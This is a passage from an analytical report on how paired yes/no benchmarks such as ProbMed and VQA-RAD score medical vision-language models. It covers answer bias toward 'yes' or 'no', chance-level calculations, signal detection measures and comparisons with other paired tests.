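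Neither version of the paper gives enough figures to calculate all four shares. The 2024 scores give *a* and *b* but only the sum of *c* and *d*. The 2025 scores give *a* and *d* but only the sum of *b* and *c*, so they don't show the direction of the errors. For example, GPT-4o's published VQA-RAD scores imply that it got both questions right in 65 of the 118 pairs, exactly one right in 35 and neither right in 18. They don't show whether it mostly answered "yes" twice or "no" twice in those 35 pairs.

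This way of sorting answers has a precedent outside medicine. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) erased objects from everyday photographs and asked the same question before and after, such as whether there was an apple in the picture. They called *a* "true understanding", *b* and *c* two forms of "stubbornness", and *d* "ignorance". The larger version of LLaVA-v1.5, a general-purpose model, scored 24.3% on *a*, 72.0% on *b*, 3.5% on *c* and 0.2% on *d*. The 72.0% are cases in which it reported the object both before and after it was erased. These answers don't establish stubbornness, though, because a model that looked at the second photograph and failed to notice the change would give the same two answers as one that ignored both photographs.

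### Seven models on VQA-RAD

LLaVA-v1's four counts in the previous section came from combining the scores in Yan and colleagues' preprint with those in the published paper. The same arithmetic works for the other six models that appear in both versions. The table shows the resulting counts, which appear in neither version, for the 118 VQA-RAD pairs.

| Model | Both right (*a*) | Only original right (*b*) | Only adversarial right (*c*) | Both wrong (*d*) | Sensitivity − specificity (points) | Youden index × 100 |
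|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1 | 30 | 84 | 3 | 1 | +68.6 | +24.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 10 | 81 | 3 | 24 | +66.1 | −11.9 |
| LLaVA-Med | 4 | 92 | 2 | 20 | +76.3 | −13.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 55 | 30 | 16 | 17 | +11.9 | +32.2 |
| CheXagent | 25 | 38 | 43 | 12 | −4.2 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4V | 40 | 8 | 50 | 20 | −35.6 | +16.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 53 | 20 | 23 | 22 | −2.5 | +26.3 |

The calculation assumes that both versions report the same run of each model. This is likely because the paired scores match to two decimal places in all seven rows. The three LLaVA rows also support this, since their counts in the "only adversarial right" column are so small that a slightly different run could easily have produced a negative number.

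The three LLaVA models got only the original question right in 81 to 92 pairs, and only the adversarial question right in two or three. A habit of answering "yes" would produce this pattern, so the preprint's large drops for these models do point to a strong tendency to say "yes".

GPT-4V has the opposite pattern. It passed fewer pairs than MiniGPT-v2 or Gemini Pro, although a reader of the preprint could take its small 2024 drop of 6.78 points as a sign that adversarial questions hardly affect it. The drop comes from eight pairs in which GPT-4V got only the original question right. In another 50 pairs it got only the "no" question right, but the 2024 drop excludes these because the model had already failed the original question.

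GPT-4V did not tend to answer "yes" on this set. Even if it answered "yes" to all 28 adversarial questions it got wrong, it would have said "yes" to only 76 of the 236 questions. Some of its 50 failures on original questions may be refusals, so we can't tell from the counts how much of this was a preference for "no" and how much was declining to answer.

Two models can have nearly the same 2025 drop but err in different ways. The drop was 34.3 points for CheXagent and 35.6 for LLaVA-v1.6, but LLaVA-v1.6 had 81 pairs in one direction and 3 in the other, while CheXagent had 38 and 43. Correcting LLaVA-v1.6 would require it to answer "yes" less often, which would not help CheXagent.

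CheXagent may still have answering habits despite its even split. It got exactly one question right in 81 of the 118 pairs. If its success on the two questions had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 58, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. Unless refusals explain it, CheXagent tended to give the same answer to both questions in a pair, "yes" in some pairs and "no" in others. A program that answers "yes" to every question about size and "no" to every question about abnormality would do the same without using the image. So would a model that uses the image crudely, answering "yes" to any question about an X-ray that looks unhealthy and "no" to any question about one that looks normal.

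Pairs with two wrong answers also need careful interpretation, because many of the VQA-RAD adversarial questions are negations. Suppose a model misses a pleural effusion, answering "no" when asked whether there is one and "yes" when asked whether the chest is free of effusion. Both answers are wrong, but they agree that there is no effusion. The model has interpreted the wording correctly but misread the image. Two wrong answers on a substituted pair are stranger, because the model has missed a finding that is present and reported one that is absent.

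This may help to explain why two wrong answers are common on VQA-RAD, where six of the seven models got both wrong in 12 to 24 pairs, but made up at most 0.6% of the cases for any model in *BEAF*. Moon and colleagues did not change the wording, so a model could get both answers wrong only by missing an object while it was in the photograph and reporting it after it was removed.

### Models lean in both directions

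The published ProbMed paper reports the direction of errors for two models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. Yan and colleagues sorted their failures into denying a real finding, accepting a false one and refusing to answer, counting only images on which the model had passed the earlier, easier questions. On questions about conditions, GPT-4V's failures were 52% denials, 42% false acceptances and 6% refusals, while Gemini Pro's were 39% denials, 60% false acceptances and 1% refusals. GPT-4V leaned slightly toward denial here as well, though much less than on VQA-RAD.

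The same breakdown for positions is usable only for Gemini Pro, which accepted a false position in 77% of its failures. GPT-4V's four figures for positions match Gemini Pro's four figures for conditions to the second decimal place, which is almost certainly a copying error. The preprint has the same duplicated figures.

Other researchers have reported direction as a separate score. *HallusionBench* (2023), a set of yes/no questions about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions, reports the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". On complete pairs with no refusals, this difference equals (*b* − *c*) ÷ 2. It also reports the share of wrong answers that were "yes", which should be close to one half for a model with no bias toward either answer.

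When people graded the answers, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.27 and 0.76 on these two measures, a clear lean toward "yes", and GPT-4V scored 0.066 and 0.60, a slight one. On the VQA-RAD pairs, GPT-4V would score about −0.18 on the first measure, a lean toward "no", or lower if it refused some adversarial questions. The same product can thus lean in different directions on different sets of questions, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence of a fixed tendency.

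Chest X-ray tests from 2026 include an extreme case of each habit. Lotfinia and colleagues took the questions a model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. They then calculated the Youden index of the new answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything and scored exactly 0. Mistral-Small-4-119B, a general-purpose model with nearly the opposite habit, answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about whether a finding was present and scored 1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The other three general-purpose and medical models that received both image and question scored between 22.7 and 30.9 points.

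The newest commercial models still tend to answer "yes" in at least one kind of paired test. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to paint over the lesion in each of 219 medical images. As a control, they painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same yes/no question.

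The nine models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that contained the lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which the lesion had been erased. The main measure is the share of erased images on which the model did not report the finding (because it answered "absent" or passed the case on), minus the same share for the control images. Gurram and colleagues describe it as a Youden index for the pair, so it is another form of *a* − *d*. It ranged from 0.269 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.470 for its Gemini 4 Argon. Those two models differed by less than one percentage point on the images with lesions, so accuracy on those images alone would barely have distinguished them.

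The models' "yes" answers depended on seeing a real scan, even if they did not depend enough on the lesion. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the lesion images with a plain gray rectangle, none of the nine models reported a finding on any of them. The models asked for a better image instead.

"Yes" may also have been the correct answer for some of the erased images. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported a finding 43.3% of the time, so imperfect erasure explains only part of the imbalance.

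### A drop without any habit

Imagine a model that leans neither way and gets each question right with probability *p*. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent, so that an error on one question of a pair makes an error on the other neither more nor less likely. Its averaged accuracy is *p* and its paired accuracy is *p*². The drop is

*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it passes 81% of the pairs, 9 points below its accuracy on individual questions. If the chance is 70%, it passes 49%, a drop of 21 points. The score drops because a pass requires two right answers, and an imperfect model will sometimes get only one.

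GPT-4o's averaged accuracy on ProbMed is 76.31%. A model with the same accuracy, independent errors and no bias toward either answer would pass 58.2% of the pairs, a drop of 18.1 points. GPT-4o's published paired score is 55.60%, a drop of 20.71 points. Yan and colleagues cite that drop as evidence that GPT-4o is vulnerable to adversarial questions, but most of it would also occur in the unbiased model.

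The comparison is rough because the overall score combines easy and hard questions. The next table separates them and weights each image type by its number of images. The mean of the four averaged accuracies is 76.31%, which matches the published total.

| GPT-4o on ProbMed | Averaged accuracy (%) | Paired accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with independent errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
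| Scan type | 98.5 | 97.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Organ | 84.3 | 68.1 | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Condition | 60.4 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 23.9 |
| Position | 62.1 | 24.1 | 38.0 | 23.5 |

For three of the four question types, the drops are larger than independent errors would produce, and the difference is greatest for conditions and positions, the types scored under the all-questions rule. At 62.1% accuracy per question, a model with independent errors would pass 39% of images with one position pair and 15% of images with two. GPT-4o's 24.1% lies between these figures. The all-questions rule could therefore explain much of the extra drop, but the published scores don't allow a cleaner test.

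On VQA-RAD, where each pair stands alone, GPT-4o's accuracy drops by 14.83 points, less than the 21.0 points the formula predicts from its averaged accuracy of 69.91%. Its right answers must therefore have tended to fall in the same pairs, as one would expect from negated questions.

The formula can be extended to cover any model. Let *p* be the averaged accuracy and *t* half the difference between sensitivity and specificity. Then, for complete pairs,

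2025 drop = *p*(1 − *p*) + *t*² − (*ad* − *bc*)

The term *t*² is the effect of favoring one answer. Squaring removes the sign, so the drop doesn't show whether the model favors "yes" or "no". The last term measures whether a model that gets one question in a pair right is more likely to get the other right too. It reduces the drop if so, and is zero if the errors are independent.

For LLaVA-v1.6 on VQA-RAD, the three terms contribute 24.6, 10.9 and 0.0 points to the drop. For CheXagent, they contribute 24.7, 0.0 and 9.6. A strong lean toward "yes" increases LLaVA-v1.6's drop, while repeating the same answer within pairs increases CheXagent's, and the totals differ by about a point. The first term's roughly 25 points for each model can't be attributed simply to ordinary mistakes, because a program that always answers "yes" also gets 25 points from that term, and another 25 from the second.

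Squaring also makes a moderate lean hard to notice from the 2025 drop alone. If a model's sensitivity is 20 points higher than its specificity, *t* is 0.1 and *t*² adds one point to the drop. Doctors would care about a 20-point gap, since it means many more false alarms than missed findings.

Averaged accuracy also limits how large the drop can be. A model that gets 98.5% of single questions right can't lose more than 1.5 points when scored on pairs, because even if each mistake fell in a different pair, it would still get 97% of pairs right. GPT-4o's scan-type result is at that limit. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues note that adversarial pairs generally affect more capable models less. This is partly because highly accurate models make too few mistakes to have a large drop, even if all those mistakes come from the same habit.

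### Two models that misidentified the type of scan

ProbMed's scan-type questions are a good place to apply the four outcomes, because each image has exactly one such pair and the answer key is rarely in doubt.

MiniGPT-v2 has an averaged accuracy of 50.00% and a paired accuracy of 0% on 750 abdominal CT scans. These figures show that it got exactly one question right in every pair, as a constant answer would, but not which answer it usually gave. The preprint also reports an accuracy of 99.2% on the original questions alone, which means that MiniGPT-v2 got only the original question right in 744 pairs and only the adversarial question right in the other six. In those 744 pairs, it agreed that the image was a CT scan and also agreed that it was an MRI or an X-ray.

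On ProbMed's 270 brain CT scans, MiniGPT-v2 passed only 3 of the scan-type pairs but 250 of the organ pairs. It accepted almost any type of scan, but nearly always said "no" when asked whether a brain image showed an abdomen, a chest or a spine. A general inclination to say "yes" can't explain both results. MiniGPT-v2 evidently used the image to recognize the brain, but said "yes" by default about the scan type, which it either could not recognize or did not check.

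CheXagent's result on brain MRI looks worse and has a different explanation. Its averaged accuracy on 566 scans is 20.40% and its paired accuracy is 0%. A model that answered only "yes" or only "no" would get one question right in each pair and average 50%. By the formula for *a* − *d*, CheXagent must have got both questions wrong in about 59% of the pairs. Given the preprint's original-only accuracy of 1.41%, CheXagent got only the original question right in 8 pairs, only the adversarial question right in 223, and both wrong in 335.

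In most of those 335 pairs, CheXagent presumably denied that an MRI was an MRI and accepted that it was a CT scan or an X-ray. Refusals or unreadable replies would also count as wrong, but they are unlikely to explain so many failures, since CheXagent passed 85% of the scan-type pairs on brain X-rays.

CheXagent's developers trained it only on chest X-rays, so it might answer without using the image, by saying "yes" when a question names X-rays and "no" otherwise. If the adversarial questions named X-rays and CT scans equally often, this rule would get both answers wrong in about 283 of the 566 pairs. The actual number is higher, so CheXagent must also have said "yes" to some questions that named CT scans.

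The CT results also count against a rule based purely on the name. CheXagent correctly answered "yes" to the CT question for 57% of abdominal CT scans but only 20% of chest CT scans. The question does not mention the organ, so the difference must come from the images, which CheXagent used to some extent, but badly.

Neither the 2024 drop nor the 2025 drop shows how often a model gets both questions in a pair wrong. CheXagent's drops on brain MRI are 1.4 points in 2024 and 20.4 in 2025, while MiniGPT-v2's drops on abdominal CT are 99.2 and 50.0. A reader who took a small drop as a sign of reliability would prefer CheXagent, even though it got both questions wrong in most of its pairs.

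Saying "yes" twice can also be a reasonable response to what an image shows. When the question was about the organ, GPT-4V answered the original question correctly but the adversarial one incorrectly for 1 of the 270 brain CT scans and 27% of the chest X-rays. Gemini Pro's figures were 6% and 23%. A habit of saying "yes" regardless of the image would give similar rates for both. The difference is probably due to anatomy, since a brain scan shows no abdomen, while an ordinary chest X-ray includes part of the spine and usually the top of the abdomen. ProbMed's key requires "no" when the adversarial question names the spine or abdomen, so a model that detected the vertebrae and answered "yes" would fail the pair.

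## Do the models really do worse than random guessing?

The best-known claim about ProbMed is that leading AI models scored worse on it than random guessing would. For GPT-4o and GPT-4V, this claim depends on published chance levels that are too high. If chance is the score expected from flipping a coin for every question, both models scored above chance on questions about conditions and positions. Gemini Pro scored above chance on conditions and at about chance on positions. Most of the open models did score below chance on these questions, but a model can score below chance even if it can partly tell present findings from absent ones.

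### Scores by question type

The table shows the published paired scores of the three proprietary models and three of the nine open ones. Abnormality questions have no partner, so their scores are ordinary accuracies. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 is a medical version of LLaVA.

| Paired accuracy on ProbMed (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | CheXagent | LLaVA-v1 | Published chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
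| Scan type | 97.03 | 92.51 | 96.47 | 56.14 | 37.25 | 25.30 | 25.00 |
| Organ | 68.13 | 71.73 | 75.69 | 67.96 | 33.75 | 41.92 | 25.00 |
| Abnormality | 61.79 | 53.30 | 60.29 | 49.12 | 73.31 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Condition | 29.30 | 35.19 | 27.93 | 21.91 | 28.52 | 0.35 | 35.67 |
| Position | 24.06 | 22.40 | 18.44 | 11.65 | 7.48 | 0.14 | 36.48 |
| Overall | 55.60 | 55.28 | 55.08 | 40.19 | 30.61 | 19.30 | 32.13 |

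Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro "perform worse than random guessing on specialized ...", but in the results section they describe the same scores as "close to random guessing". The stronger version spread further, including to VentureBeat's *Embarrassingly simple probe finds AI in medical image diagnosis worse than random*. The article quotes a post by Xin Eric Wang, one of the paper's authors, on whether AI can be trusted with medical image diagnosis: "No, and they are even worse than random."

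The claim can only apply to questions about conditions and positions, because all three models beat 50% on abnormality questions and did far better than chance on scan types and organs. Even by the published chance level, the claim is doubtful for GPT-4V on conditions. GPT-4V scored 35.19% against a chance level of 35.67%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 1.16 points across its three runs. On chest X-rays, which make up about half of the benchmark, it scored 39.35% on conditions, above the published chance level of 37.59% for those images.

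These results are out of date. The newest models on the leaderboard in Yan and colleagues' code repository are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and nobody appears to have published ProbMed scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Searches for ProbMed also return an unrelated 2025 method with the same name.

Some ProbMed scores published elsewhere use a different measure. *MedMax* (2024), which introduces a training set for biomedical models, lists 48.3% for GPT-4o and 78.7% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, an open medical model. These figures appear to count each question separately, so HuatuoGPT-Vision's 78.7% isn't comparable with GPT-4o's paired score of 55.60%. The unpaired figures also differ between papers. Yan and colleagues report an averaged accuracy of 76.31% for GPT-4o, 28 points higher than *MedMax* does.

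### What a guesser would score

Flipping a coin for each question gives a 50% chance of getting each answer right and a 25% chance of passing a pair. Yan and colleagues use this 25% as the baseline for questions about scan types and organs. A paired medical test from USC (2024), in which models answer the same question about two images, has the same baseline. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 19.89% on that test, which is worse than random guessing. It chose the same answer for both images in 58.52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

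ProbMed's chance levels for conditions and positions, however, are about 36%, and Yan and colleagues do not explain how they calculated them. Guessing by coin flip gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. Questions about normal images are unpaired, so a coin flip gets them right half the time, but this explains only part of the difference. If the abnormality questions are evenly split, the question totals imply that 1,126 of the 6,303 images are normal, which would raise the chance level for conditions to about 29.5%. Position questions are always paired, so their chance level should be 25%.

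A guesser who knows that exactly one answer in each pair is "yes" would pass 50% of pairs by guessing which one. This is not a fair comparison for the models, because they answered each question without being told that it was paired with another.

The published levels seem to combine the two ways of guessing. They closely match a rule that gives an image with one pair a 50% chance and an image with several pairs a 25% chance for each pair, multiplied together. Two pairs therefore give 6.25%, which is correct for coin flips under the all-questions rule, but a single pair should give 25% rather than 50%.

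Brain X-rays are a convenient test of this rule because there are only 79. The published position scores are nearly all multiples of 1/45, which implies that 45 of these images have a recorded position. If 42 have one position pair and three have two, the rule gives the published 47.08%. For conditions, it gives the published 44.77% if three images are normal, 67 have one condition, five have two and four have three. (Yan and colleagues drop extra decimals instead of rounding.) These counts add up to 137 pairs, the same number implied by the question total. The rule fits both chance levels for chest MRI and for abdominal MRI in the same way.

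Replacing 50% with 25% for the single pairs lowers the chance level to about 23% for conditions and 19% for positions. These are estimates, because the published figures do not include the exact number of images with a single pair. The next table compares these chance levels with those for other ways of guessing.

| Way of guessing | Conditions (%) | Positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 0 |
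| Always "no" | 18 | 0 |
| A coin flip per question, all pairs for an image required | about 23 | about 19 |
| A coin flip per question, each pair scored separately | 29.5 | 25 |
| Published chance level | 35.67 | 36.48 |
| Knowing that one answer in each pair is "yes", each pair scored separately | 50 | 50 |

On conditions, the three proprietary models score above the flat chance rate of 25%. On positions, the chance rate is lower, an estimated 19%, because an image with several pairs counts as correct only if the model passes all of them. GPT-4o (24.06%) and GPT-4V (22.40%) are above that estimate and Gemini Pro (18.44%) is about level with it, although all three would be below chance if measured against 25%. All nine open models are below 19% on positions, with LLaVA-Med-v1.5 the highest at 11.65%.

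The correction also lowers the chance level for the whole benchmark from 32.13% to about 25%, which puts CheXagent (30.61%) and MiniGPT-v2 (27.67%) above chance instead of below it.

Beating coin flips shows little skill, though. A program that always answers "no" passes the condition questions for every normal image, because each normal image has only one and its answer is "no". On chest X-rays, where about 31% of the images are normal, the program would score 31.2% on conditions without using the images. GPT-4o scored 32.13% there and Gemini Pro 25.83%. GPT-4V's 39.35% and CheXagent's 42.75% are better evidence of some skill.

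### Two open models below chance

Averaged accuracy gives a simpler test for position questions, because their "yes" and "no" answers are evenly split. Random guessing scores 50%, as does always giving the same answer. Weighted by the number of images, GPT-4o averaged 62.1%, GPT-4V 57.9% and Gemini Pro 57.2%. All three scored above 50% on each of the benchmark's 12 combinations of organ and scan type. The lowest score was Gemini Pro's 54.97% on chest X-rays. The models were therefore more likely to say "yes" to a true position than to a false one, though not by much.

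The same test separates two open models that both scored below chance on position pairs. LLaVA-v1 passed 0.14% of the images, and its averaged accuracy was within a point of 50% on every image type, so its answers contained essentially no information about which position was right. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 passed 11.65%, also well below chance, but its averaged accuracy was 55.5%, and it was above 50% on all 12 image types. It had some ability to tell true positions from false ones, which its paired score did not show.

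That ability need not come from the image, since a model can reject an implausible position from the wording alone.

### How a model can discriminate and still score below chance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes/no judgments, separates two quantities that a paired score combines. It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the answer is "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, defines the first quantity, *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), as the distance between the average evidence when the right answer is "yes" and when it is "no", measured in units of the spread of the evidence. The second, the criterion *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

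A *d*′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two cases apart. A negative *c* means that it needs little evidence to say "yes", and a positive *c* that it needs a lot. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, the chances of a "yes" are those given in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026):

chance of "yes" when the finding is present = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

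chance of "yes" when the finding is absent = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Passing a pair takes a "yes" and then a "no", so if the evidence for the two questions is independent,

paired accuracy = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) × Φ(*d*′/2 + *c*)

The next table keeps *d*′ at 1 and changes only the criterion. In the first row, the model favors neither answer and its balanced accuracy is 69%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if two photographs show the same animal, gives the same figure for a *d*′ of 1 and describes that *d*′ as "moderate".

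| Criterion, with *d*′ = 1 | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Averaged accuracy (%) | Paired accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lean) | 69 | 69 | 69 | 48 |
| −1 (leans toward "yes") | 93 | 31 | 62 | 29 |
| −1.5 (leans further) | 98 | 16 | 57 | 16 |

All three models separate present from absent findings equally well, but the first passes nearly half of the pairs and the last passes only 16%, well below the 25% expected from coin flips. A model with a *d*′ of 1 falls below 25% when its criterion is more than about 1.1 from the midpoint in either direction. A coin has a *d*′ of 0, but it scores higher than such a model because it favors neither answer.

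On the VQA-RAD pairs, LLaVA-v1 correctly answered 97% of the original questions and 28% of the adversarial ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about −1.2. It passed 25.42% of pairs, almost exactly the coin-flip rate. MiniGPT-v2 passed 46.61%, but its *d*′ was only about 0.8, with a criterion near −0.2. On these figures, LLaVA-v1 could tell the two kinds of question apart at least as well as MiniGPT-v2 but passed far fewer pairs because it leaned toward "yes".

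The ranking by *d*′ is uncertain because LLaVA-v1 got only four of the 118 original questions wrong, and a few more errors would lower its *d*′ noticeably. MiniGPT-v2 comes out slightly ahead by the Youden index, which doesn't assume bell curves. LLaVA-v1 does not appear to be guessing at random by either measure.

The theory is useful here only if a model's lean (its criterion) can change without changing its ability to discriminate (*d*′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models judging texts. Attempts to shift the models' lean mostly moved the criterion and left *d*′ approximately unchanged. The criterion also depended on the prompt, so a low ProbMed score may partly reflect how the question was worded, although the experiment did not involve medical images.

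### Two readers and three models

A comparison with human readers shows how differently a lean can affect models, whether or not they are similar in ability. Lotfinia and colleagues compared two human readers with several AI models on chest X-rays, using 100 findings that were present and 100 that were absent. The table gives approximate sensitivities and specificities for three of the models, calculated from the published differences between the models and the readers. The questions were not paired, so the last column estimates how many pairs each model would pass if its errors on present and absent findings were independent.

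| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | *d*′ | Criterion | Pairs passed, if errors are independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 86 | 86 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 74 |
| Second reader | 90 | 74 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 67 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85 | 54 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 46 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 57 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 42 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 11 | 92 | 0.2 | +1.3 | 10 |

Gemma-4-26B found nearly as many of the present findings as the readers did, but it also reported almost half of the absent ones. Mistral-Small-4-119B would pass only 10% of pairs and has almost no ability to discriminate, whereas LLaVA-v1 had some despite its low score on VQA-RAD. Paired accuracy alone would not distinguish these two cases.

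Even the better reader would fail about a quarter of these pairs, and under the all-questions rule would pass only about 55% of images with two pairs. A perfect ProbMed score on conditions is therefore not a realistic standard for a person. Yan and colleagues do not report how doctors score on the benchmark.

### Choosing between two statements

A forced choice removes the bias toward answering "yes". The tester shows the model two statements, such as "there is pleural thickening in the upper and middle lung fields" and "there is pleural thickening in the lower lung fields", and asks which is true. A low threshold for "yes" doesn't affect the answer, because the model has to compare the evidence for the two statements.

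For a *d*′ of 1, signal detection theory predicts that the model will be right 76% of the time in a forced choice, whatever its criterion, compared with 50% for random guessing. The formula is Φ(*d*′/√2), with the √2 included because the model compares two uncertain amounts of evidence, and their difference varies more than either does alone. The model with a criterion of −1.5 would therefore score 9 points below random guessing on yes/no pairs and 26 points above it in a forced choice, with the same ability in both.

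The prediction assumes that the evidence for the two statements is independent, which is doubtful when both are about the same image. An X-ray that looks generally unhealthy might increase the evidence for both. If the two amounts of evidence had a correlation of 0.5, a model with a *d*′ of 1 and no lean would pass about 42% of yes/no pairs instead of 48%. But it would choose the correct statement 84% of the time instead of 76%, because anything that raises the evidence for both statements equally doesn't change which has more.

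Researchers already use forced choices to estimate *d*′ in language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gave models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each and converted the share of correct answers into a *d*′. Neither version of the ProbMed paper reports a forced-choice test, so the figures above are predictions.

Yan and colleagues preferred yes/no questions because, they say, citing earlier evidence, models favor certain options in multiple-choice tests and change their answers when the order changes. This also happens in medical tests. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) found that the position of the correct option changed accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. A tester can reduce this effect by asking each question in both orders.

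A forced choice is also easier in one respect, because one of the statements is guaranteed to be true. A radiologist looking at a new scan has no such guarantee. Clinical use requires a model both to rank statements and to decide when the evidence is strong enough to report a finding. The forced-choice score measures only the first ability, while the paired score measures both.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from a model's internal state, without changing the model. On the closed-ended VQA-RAD questions, Gemma-4B, a general-purpose model, had an accuracy of 52.47% when it answered in the ordinary way, while the classifier reached 72.24%. This suggests that the model held useful information that its answers did not express. But the classifier learned from up to 1,000 examples with correct answers, while the model was given none. The classifier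 may have learned which answer usually goes with which kind of question, so the gain does not show how much of the information came from the image.

### Denying, accepting and refusing

Yan and colleagues break down GPT-4V's and Gemini Pro's failures and give each model's accuracy at each step. A condition question counted only if the model had correctly identified the scan type, the organ, and whether there was an abnormality. The error columns show percentages of each model's failures.

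| Step and model | Accuracy (%) | Denied a true finding or position | Accepted a false one | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, GPT-4V | 36.90 | 51.69 | 42.12 | 6.18 |
| Condition, Gemini Pro | 39.97 | 39.04 | 59.69 | 1.26 |
| Position, GPT-4V (as printed) | 39.97 | 39.04 | 59.69 | 1.26 |
| Position, Gemini Pro | 26.40 | 23.31 | 76.68 | 0.00 |

In the published version, Yan and colleagues write that failures on conditions and positions came "largely" from accepting false findings. That is true of Gemini Pro. For GPT-4V, the only row that appears to support the statement is the position row, which is probably the copying error noted earlier. The only usable GPT-4V row shows more denials than false acceptances.

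Normal images may also affect the condition rows. By the counts above, only about 2,252 images have an abnormality question, and half of them are normal. If the normal ones were included at the next step, each would contribute a single condition question whose answer is "no". A model can fail such a question by accepting a false finding or refusing to answer, but not by denying a true finding. The condition rows could therefore exaggerate the tendency to accept false findings. Gemini Pro's position row, which shows the strongest lean toward "yes", doesn't have this problem because normal images have no position questions.

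Refusals make comparisons with random guessing harder, because a guesser never refuses. On abnormality questions, GPT-4V's accuracy in this analysis was 66.06% and Gemini Pro's was 67.05%. But about a third of GPT-4V's failures were refusals, while Gemini Pro never refused. On the questions it answered, GPT-4V was right about 74% of the time. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on how the system is used. A system that passes a difficult scan to a doctor may be safer than one that guesses, but it is less useful if it does so often.

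The more recent *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) gave ten models 250 questions that each contained an incorrect clinical claim. The models resisted the claim 15.8% of the time on average, and the best, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so 38.0% of the time. GPT-4o scored 34.4% on these questions but 99.2% on questions that didn't match the type of image. On ProbMed, it similarly recognized scan types almost perfectly but did poorly on findings. However, the test didn't pair the false claims with true ones, so a model could have scored well by rejecting every claim, without being able to tell true claims from false ones.

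## What do other paired and adversarial tests find?

Other medical tests find the same weakness that ProbMed found. Some keep the question and change the image, some add a misleading hint, and one has the model choose between two captions. These designs are not interchangeable, because a model can pass one without using the image and fail another for reasons unrelated to answer habits. Most of the ideas come from earlier tests on everyday pictures.

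### Tests on everyday pictures

Paired scoring is at least a decade old. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people slightly altered clipart scenes to reverse the answer to a yes/no question. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) scored models on these pairs and noted that a program guessing from the question alone would get about half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

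*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to photographs. The people who wrote questions for an earlier dataset, VQA, could see each photograph, so they tended to ask about things it contained. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. To correct this, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs for each question and asked them to pick one for which the answer was different. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of image and question. The model that won a 2016 VQA contest got 81.2% of yes/no questions right on the old dataset but 70.4% on the new one. Another model gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. After training on the new data, it got both right in 17.7%.

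*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. Each of its 500 photographs has three questions about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects are random in one version and common across the collection in another. In the third, "adversarial" version, they are objects that often appear with those in the photograph. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, correctly answered "yes" for 93% to 94% of the present objects in every version. Its published scores imply that it correctly answered "no" for 84% of the absent objects in the random version, 69% in the common-object version and 55% in the adversarial version. ProbMed could also become considerably harder if its false findings were more plausible. POPE doesn't score pairs,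 and a program that always answers "yes" gets 66.7% on its main measure, F1.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", in 14 categories ranging from counting to translation. Its "accuracy" is averaged accuracy and its "accuracy+" is paired accuracy, the same two measures that Yan and colleagues adopted for ProbMed in 2025. On counting, mPLUG-Owl scored 50% and 0%, the same as a model that always gives one answer. On celebrities, GPT-4V scored 0% on both, probably because it declined to name people. MME adds the two percentages, so in each category always giving one answer scores 50 points out of 200, and random guessing scores 75 on average.

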